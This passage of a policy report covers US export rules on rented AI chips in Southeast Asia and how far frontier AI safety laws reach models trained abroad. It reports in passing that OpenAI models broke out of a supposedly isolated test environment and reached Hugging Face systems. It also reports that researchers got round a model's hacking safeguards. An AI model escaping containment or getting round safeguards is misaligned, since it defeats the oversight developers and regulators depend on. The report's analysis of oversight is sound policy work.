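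Operators without a licence can also leave. They need no licence in the Philippines or India, so a company planning its next site may choose one of them even if land and power are cheaper in Malaysia. Such a move is riskier because the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the rule, and a country that attracts many departing operators will probably draw the Secretary's attention.

### The dispute over earlier deployments

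The rule includes statements about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese customers before November 2026. Morrison Foerster call these statements "significant but contestable". They matter because civil penalties for export violations can reach twice the value of the transaction, or $5 billion for a cluster with $2.5 billion of hardware.

The operators' main defence is a 2009 advisory opinion that put rented computing time outside the export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities (2026)*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The alert concludes that US export controls did not bar such remote access before the new rule. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the House bill on the subject, argued that physical export controls did not apply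 to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

The government could have a better case if a Chinese tenant chose the chips, paid for them in advance and had sole control of the servers. A prosecutor could then argue that the chips were destined for that company from the beginning, which the ownership test has covered since 2023. Other cases could depend on what a supplier knew about military use. An ordinary rental contract, in which the operator owns the hardware and can cut off the customer, looks much safer.

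The 90-day period also fits poorly with a claim that earlier service was unlawful, since officials do not normally give people time to continue an offence. Officials could answer that the period is a practical concession to avoid sudden shutdowns and does not settle what the law was before. Until a court decides or the Bureau revises the text, operators may hesitate to apply for a licence, because an application would document their past service to Chinese customers.

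### What host governments control

Malaysia has the most specific permit requirement of the five countries. Since 14 July 2025, anyone who exports American high-performance AI chips from Malaysia, or moves them through the country, has needed a permit under its Strategic Trade Act. Companies must also give the authorities at least 30 days' notice if they know or suspect that a chip not on the official control list will be misused. The government said this would close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list.

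Malaysia's permit targets illicit re-export. It gives officials no authority over a Chinese company that logs in to servers in Johor, because no chip leaves the country. Malaysia can therefore enforce the permit perfectly and still host the kind of cluster that the United States now restricts.

Singapore controls strategic goods mainly through lists agreed among many countries. Its ministers have said that it is not obliged to enforce another country's unilateral export rules, but that they will not tolerate companies that use Singapore to deceive suppliers. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading sellers of servers with Nvidia chips about who would use the equipment. Fraud law does not help against a buyer who openly rents chips to a Chinese customer, because that buyer has not lied.

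Thailand's main export control law, passed in 2019, concerns goods linked to weapons of mass destruction. Officials could use it to stop a shipment if they had evidence that the goods were meant for such weapons, but it does not easily cover a server bound for a commercial AI company. Thailand does not appear to have a permit specifically for AI chips, as Malaysia does.

The US government wants these governments to do more, and the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in its export rules. The introduction to the November rule offers no reward comparable to the easier licensing that neutral countries could earn in the 1980s. There is also no published standard that a government could meet to get off the list by improving its inspections.

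Threats may still work, because exports to the United States matter more to Malaysia or Thailand than data centres do. But threats also give a government a reason to look strict, and stopping a truck at the port looks stricter than auditing cloud contracts.

### Who will enforce it

Most of the public record on enforcement comes from the Megaspeed case, in which the Commerce Department took 17 months to go from inspection to blacklisting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had acted too late. According to ABC News, President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, more inspectors would not have shortened the delay.

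But staff are scarce. CNAS reported in 2023 that the United States had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The number may have risen since, but the work has grown too, because officials must now decide licence applications for five more countries and for rental contracts worldwide.

A small team could, within a year, visit all 85 large data centres that the New York Times counted in Southeast Asia. The visits would show whether the chips are still in their racks, but the new control depends on who uses them. To establish this, inspectors would need contracts, ownership records and usage logs, and they would have to check again whenever tenants changed.

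Much of the work therefore falls on companies. Nvidia and the server makers have to question their buyers, and the operators have to question their tenants. Nvidia's four-day approval of Megaspeed gives little reason to trust voluntary checks, though the penalties are clearer now. Monthly reports from American companies will show officials where they send chips, but officials are probably more worried about other shipments.

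Another problem is that the Bureau of Industry and Security has to enforce a rule it did not write. The bureau announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was the first such case they had seen. The bureau can enforce a rule written elsewhere, but its licensing officers will have to interpret terms they did not choose, and operators will be asking them for answers before February.

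One Senate proposal would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to check that they have not gone to unauthorised places. Tracking would help against illicit re-export but would do little to control rental, since renting a chip does not move it.

SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has already reached China. If the chips are as efficient as those at OpenAI's Abilene site, that equals about 1.9 million H100s, almost three times Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through the end of 2025. The H100 figure would be lower if the chips are older, and the two estimates probably end on different dates. But if SemiAnalysis is roughly right, illicit re-export could grow enough to replace much of the rental that the rule blocks.

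### Arguments over the rule

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had "been exploiting for years", in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Forbidding a company to own a chip makes little sense if it can still make full use of the same chip over a network, and the rule removes most of that inconsistency.

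Some critics would have decided it the other way, because the United States keeps more leverage over rented Nvidia chips than over Huawei's. ITIF (2025) had argued that sudden changes in US policy push foreign customers towards Chinese suppliers. The largest Chinese companies are beginning to switch, but there is little sign yet that Malaysian or Brazilian buyers are doing so.

If Chinese chip factories need five years to catch up, the rule may hold back Chinese frontier training through a period that many officials consider decisive, but if they need only one or two, it mostly gives Huawei more customers.

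Operators may object to the low threshold because it covers customers that would need more than four years for a frontier run. A threshold ten times higher would not affect most ordinary business, and a Chinese company would still need 11 sites to match ByteDance's plan. But 11 sites would be much easier to arrange than the 109 needed under the lower threshold, and a cluster of 7,580 H100s can train a useful model in a few months. The case for the lower threshold is therefore stronger if officials want to limit all advanced Chinese AI work than if they care mainly about the frontier.

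The Bureau also skipped the usual round of comments before the rule took effect, relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as Johnson reports. Advance notice would have given buyers time to stockpile, as the delay before the AI Diffusion Rule's deadline did. But Tom's Hardware had already described a draft before the autumn, in *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*, and expected officials to show it to industry as early as September. Well-connected companies could have prepared, while smaller operators in Johor probably didn't learn the details until November.

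## Whether safety oversight follows AI development abroad

A chip licence for Johor or Abu Dhabi determines who may use the chips, but it rarely requires anyone to check whether the models trained on them are safe. AI safety laws are meant to address model safety. Whether they apply abroad depends on whether their duties are tied to the developer, the market where the developer offers the model, or the location of the computers. If a duty is tied to the location of the computers, a developer can avoid it by training elsewhere.

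### What each law attaches to

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the European Union, wherever the company is based or trains the model. The developer of a model above the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations has to evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model to test it, and to restrict its sale. The Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

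California's SB 53 regulates AI developers, and its definitions do not mention where a model is trained. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and it places further duties on companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. Developers report severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General enforces the law, according to TechBriefly (2025). California still needs legal authority over the company, which is easy to establish for OpenAI in San Francisco and hard for a Malaysian company with no American business.

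New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 applied to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so that version would cover a model from Abu Dhabi if New Yorkers could use it.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Whether ByteDance trains a model in Malaysia or Beijing, it needs this approval only if Chinese users will have access to the model. The assessment mainly covers content, such as politically forbidden answers.

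The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI safety. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

- FRONTIER would rely on independent organisations to assess developers, and would set no binding federal safety standards.
- MONITOR would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
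- SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Officials could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how such a law could apply to developers working abroad. Its July text, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, covers a developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Foreign commerce in American law means business between the United States and other countries, so the phrase would cover an American company that trains in Abu Dhabi, but probably not a Malaysian company that does business only in Malaysia. The American company could not stay below the bill's size thresholds by spending its money abroad, because development costs in foreign commerce count towards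 them.

| Law or bill | Attaches to | Applies to a model trained abroad? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Market | Yes, if the developer offers it in the EU | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Yes, if California has authority over the developer | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Market or place | Yes, if it operates in New York | From January 2027 |
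| China's 2023 measures | Market | Yes, if the Chinese public can use it | In force |
| FRONTIER | Developer with US business | Yes, for American developers | Bill |
| MONITOR | Release of the model | Probably, if the release includes the United States | Bill |
| SAFE AI | Developer's use and release | Probably, for American developers | Discussion draft |

Developers therefore escape very little regulation by moving their servers abroad, but distance makes violations harder to detect. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

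### Three developers abroad

The answers below describe the law in early December 2026, without the pending bills.

| Power | US developer in Abu Dhabi | Chinese developer in Malaysia | Local developer in either country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand an evaluation | EU, if the model is on sale there | EU or China, if the model is on sale there | EU, if the model is on sale there |
| Receive an incident report | California, the EU, and New York from 2027 | EU, if the model is on sale there; California in theory | EU, if the model is on sale there |
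| Enter the site | Emirati authorities | Malaysian authorities | Host authorities |
| Stop a run | Developer, site operator, Emirati authorities | Developer, cloud company, Malaysian authorities | Developer, site operator, host authorities |

If OpenAI trained a model at Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, its duties to California and the EU would stay the same, although the Emirates appear to have no law that requires tests of frontier models. Neither California nor the EU could send inspectors to the site without Emirati consent. They would have to rely on OpenAI's records and on access to the model, which an evaluator in Brussels could have over a network.

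The reporting duty also has a gap that applies regardless of location. *Sovereign by necessity* recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment the company thought was isolated and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. California's definition of loss of control requires death or bodily injury, so a similar incident in Abu Dhabi might not be reportable in California unless the models had also deceived their developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk. The July text of FRONTIER makes loss of control alone reportable.

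No federal statute in force expressly lets American officials stop a training run on safety grounds. The SAFE AI draft would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after enactment, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a separate bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies under that bill, according to *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026). An American company would have to obey such an order even for a site in Abu Dhabi, because its managers and most of its assets are in the United States.

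The Chinese company ByteDance plans a cluster of 36,000 B200s in Malaysia that could pass the EU's training-compute threshold in about a day and a half at its theoretical peak. If ByteDance sold the resulting model in Europe, the AI Office could test it. If it offered the model to the Chinese public, it would need Beijing's approval. If it used the model only for its own research, no government would be entitled to a safety evaluation. California's SB 53 might legally cover ByteDance because of its size and its American business, but the state would probably never learn about the training run.

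Malaysian officials could enter the building and cut its power, and the cloud company could end the rental. The United States could act through the supply of chips, since the operator needs a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep such a tenant. Refusing the licence would remove the developer for national security reasons, whether or not its model was dangerous.

Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trains the Falcon models, and the Malaysian group YTL has a language model called ILMU. Neither developer is at the frontier, but a local company with 10,000 B200s could perform 10^25 operations in about five days and 10^26 in about 51, at the chips' theoretical peak. If it sold the model only at home, none of the laws in the table would apply, and only the host government could impose safety duties. Malaysia has so far relied on voluntary guidelines while drafting an AI law.

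### What chip licences ask for

American chip licences could fill this gap, but their conditions concern theft, illicit re-export and the identity of users. This is true of the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements for certified operators, the January 2026 conditions on sales to China, and the exemptions for American companies in Malaysia and approved companies in the Emirates.

Two conditions apply more directly to the models. The AI Diffusion Rule required special permission to train frontier models outside the favoured countries, but officials could grant it without examining a model. Chinese customers that sell AI services have to promise to disclose any transfer of model weights. Officials would learn from these conditions where a powerful model was, but not whether it could help someone build a biological weapon.

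Security rules have some safety value, because a developer that protects its weights from theft also prevents thieves from removing the model's safeguards. But an operator can pass every security audit while its tenant trains a dangerous model that nobody tests.

### The June 2026 licence order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the United States put a licence requirement on AI models themselves. The Commerce Department did this through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

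The letter of 12 June went to Anthropic three days after the company launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to the models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

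Press reports said that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), writing that the demonstration had found a few known, minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. On 26 June the government exempted selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. It ended the order on 30 June after the company added safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

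The order relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule against exports that risk reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers the use of both unprecedented. The order also contradicted the Bureau of Industry and Security's long-held position that remote use is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority.

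The November rule on rented chips avoids this dispute by requiring a licence for the hardware. A control on the model has the advantage of applying wherever the developer trained it. Commerce could send OpenAI a similar letter about a model trained in Abu Dhabi, though it would have more trouble with one that ByteDance trained in Malaysia. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered weights that foreign companies produced on American-designed chips, but the United States repealed that provision in November.

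The June order also controlled access to a finished model rather than its training. It is therefore a poor substitute for a safety law, although it led a developer to strengthen its safeguards. The government published neither the letter nor any criteria for lifting the order. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes this improvisation to the lack of a legislative framework. Anthropic itself wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

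The order nevertheless affected other developers. OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress. This amounts to prior approval without a statute, and Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect make that practice law.

### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, where the host country agrees to apply some of another country's laws. Estonia set up the first one, in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement, to keep copies of government records safe from an attack at home. Luxembourg's officials may not enter it without Estonia's consent, much as with an ordinary embassy.

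Gulf governments have adapted the idea to attract foreign customers. A 2018 Bahraini decree lets a foreign customer's home law govern the data that the customer stores in Bahrain. Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 that would create three types of hub, ranging from sites for a foreign government's own use to commercial data centres where a foreign state's law covers customers' content.

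These arrangements were designed to protect data from the host's police and courts, so they do little to address the safety of models. A treaty with the Emirates could add safety oversight by letting American inspectors enter Stargate UAE and giving American orders to stop a training run legal force there. This would bring little benefit now, because Congress has not passed a frontier safety law that inspectors could enforce. The treaty would be more useful after Congress passed a law like SAFE AI, whose evaluators would need a right to work at foreign sites.

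A data embassy can also weaken oversight. If Malaysia let a Chinese company's data centre operate as one under Chinese law, Malaysian inspectors might lose their right of entry and American officials might find it even harder to check the chips. Malaysia would have given up physical access, its strongest power, in return for investment. Any such agreement should therefore keep a right of entry for safety emergencies and name the authority that receives incident reports.

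### Do safety rules create compute havens?

A compute haven is a country that attracts AI development by regulating it lightly. A government could choose this role, or the country could become a haven by accident if developers came for electricity and capital and the government never wrote safety rules. The Gulf states and Malaysia are closer to the accidental kind.

Economists have studied the same fear about pollution. Under the pollution haven hypothesis, strict environmental rules push dirty industries to countries with weak ones. Rema Hanna found in 2010 that American multinationals regulated under the Clean Air Act amendments increased their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent and their foreign output by 9 per cent. They did not favour developing countries, so they were probably not looking for the weakest rules. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor found larger effects in 2008. In the 20 American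 industries with the steepest rise in pollution costs, those costs accounted for more than half of the growth in trade with Canada and Mexico.

In climate policy, the leakage rate is the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. In a 2014 review of model simulations, Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion found an average rate of 14 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the simulations included a charge on the carbon in imports. Studies of actual trade have had mixed results. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found in 2015 that commitments under the Kyoto Protocol raised the carbon in a country's imports from uncommitted countries by about 8 per cent. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no sign in 2019 that the EU's carbon market had caused leakage in manufacturing, where permits were a small cost for most industries.

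The pollution evidence suggests that modest compliance costs move some activity but leave most of it in place. For frontier AI the cost would probably be modest. A "very large" developer under the July FRONTIER text spends at least $10 billion over three years, an average of about $3.3 billion a year. If testing, audits and reports cost it $50 million a year, that would be at most 1.5 per cent of its spending. Lokshin's model suggests that even small frictions can influence where companies put data centres, but moving them would save the $50 million only if the duties depended on where the data centres were.

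The EU AI Act works somewhat like the carbon charge on imports. Both cover companies that produce abroad but sell in Europe, so an AI developer cannot avoid the Act just by moving its servers. This approach is weakest for models used internally, because there is no sale to regulate. A company could train a powerful model abroad and use it to speed up its own research without ever offering it in Europe.

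An order to halt could cost a developer far more than compliance. By the earlier estimate, servers in a one-gigawatt data centre lose about $2.6 billion of their useful life if they sit idle for six months, 52 times the $50 million compliance cost in the example. Even if the servers could do other work, a developer that expected rivals to overtake it would have a strong reason to escape the order. To do so, it would have to move its headquarters, senior staff and assets as well as its servers, and it would still need chips from the United States and its allies. As an earlier section noted, those governments have little reason to supply a country that sets out to become a haven.

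No public evidence shows that any developer has moved training to avoid safety rules. Chinese companies went to Malaysia for chips they could not import, and American developers have kept their largest sites at home. When regulation has changed developers' behaviour, they have usually withheld products. Meta, for example, announced in 2024 that it would not release some models in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment.

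This record is short, however. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and the Commission's enforcement powers in August, while the largest data centres take from one to almost four years to build. Existing rules are also light. The record therefore offers little evidence of how developers would respond to a law that could stop their most valuable training run.

### Safety conditions in chip licences

As a licence condition, the Bureau of Industry and Security could require an operator to give notice before any training run above 10^26 operations and to refuse tenants that will not submit the finished model for testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could do the testing. Operators need new chips regularly, so they would have a reason to comply.

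The main problem is that a condition would apply in Malaysia but not in India or Norway, because the November rule ended licensing for most countries. That would give companies a reason to build in India for lighter duties, which is the haven effect the condition is meant to prevent. The condition would also not cover OpenAI, which needs no licence in the Emirates. Officials could close that gap by adding the condition to the Emirati list of approved companies, and they will have an early opportunity when G42's approval expires in April 2027.

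If officials can refuse chips for safety reasons without published standards, a host government cannot tell a safety decision from a trade threat. Clear tests and a right to appeal would help, but the June order had neither.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

Cloud companies already record, for billing, how many chips their large customers use, for how long and with what network connections. Ansari rates this information as usable now, and customer identity checks as feasible in the near term. The November rule already requires operators to find out who owns their tenants, so asking the purpose of a large run would add little work.

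An operator could base an alarm on chip-hours, without needing to see a customer's data or code. At the H100's theoretical peak, 10^26 operations take about 28 million chip-hours. The operator could ask questions when a customer reaches a tenth of that, which 4,000 H100s would do in 29 days.

Software can also help detect AI training. Ansari cites classifiers that used signals such as power draw and network traffic to identify training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to disguise their work. A customer can also split a run between cloud companies, although this slows training, or use its own data centre. A duty on cloud companies would therefore work best at rented sites such as ByteDance's, and worst for a state-backed developer that owns its chips.

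A 2023 US executive order required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, and identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Verification on the chip

A chip could count its own operations and stop at a limit unless it received a new authorisation. Officials could then check a developer's figures in Abu Dhabi without trusting the developer or the host. One design Ansari describes would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a processor. At 40,000 transistors each, they would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or half a per cent.

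The technology is not ready. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years before enough chips have the feature. If work had started in December 2026, that would mean between mid-2032 and late 2034. The H100 already has counters for operations and power, but an owner could tamper with them through the chip's firmware. For international agreements, Ansari recommends hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, since no chip is likely to resist a determined government.

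A counter also measures only the amount of computation. It could show that a run had passed 10^26 operations, but evaluators would still have to test the model. Electricity use gives a host government an even rougher measure. It can reveal a large cluster, but without other evidence it cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

### Mutual recognition of evaluations

Governments could agree to accept each other's safety tests of AI models. A developer in Abu Dhabi would then have its model tested once, by an institute that the EU, the United States and the United Arab Emirates all trusted, and send the results to all three. The United States and the EU have a similar agreement on inspections of medicine factories.

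An outside institute can learn a lot about a released model wherever the developer trained it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and the American testing centre jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, within a week of its release, though neither government had authority over Moonshot. *Sovereign by necessity* reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Outside institutes cannot test internal models without the developer's cooperation.

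Recognition could lead developers to choose the most lenient tester. Governments could limit this by recognising only named institutes and repeating a sample of tests. They would also have to agree on what counts as a dangerous result. American and Chinese officials are far from agreeing, because Chinese policymakers are mainly concerned with filing rules, content and chip restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*.

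### Objections on sovereignty and cost

Host governments may object that safety conditions give Washington control over their industry. The June order strengthened this objection, because allied governments and businesses lost access to the models without notice. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries may respond by turning to other suppliers, probably Chinese ones.

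*Sovereign by necessity* compares the situation to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. The comparison is fair for chips as well as models, but it is a stronger argument against arbitrary power to cut off access than against testing. Published criteria, joint inspections with Malaysian officials and shared results would give Malaysia knowledge it now lacks of what its tenants are building. A government that refused all of this would still have a legitimate claim to decide for itself, and chip suppliers could then decide whether to keep selling to it.

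A related objection is that software crosses borders too easily for any of this to work. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely gave up by 2000, after the knowledge had spread through publications and free software. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI, and that the United States can regulate it better at home. They are probably right that controls cannot stop the spread of published weights. But evaluation before release is not meant to stop the spread of knowledge, and training a frontier model requires a large data center that officials can find.

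Cost is a stronger objection for small operators than for frontier developers. A Johor company with a few hundred chips could not afford the audits that a large cloud company can pay for, and fixed compliance costs would push its customers towards American rivals, as the November rule may already be doing. A high compute threshold would spare it. A cluster of 1,000 H100 chips running at its theoretical peak would need more than three years to reach 10^26 operations, so its operator would have little to report. But better algorithms let developers build capable models with less compute, so the number of dangerous models below any fixed threshold will grow. Chatham House recommends combining compute thresholds with controls on the use of finished models, because it expects developers to get round any single control.
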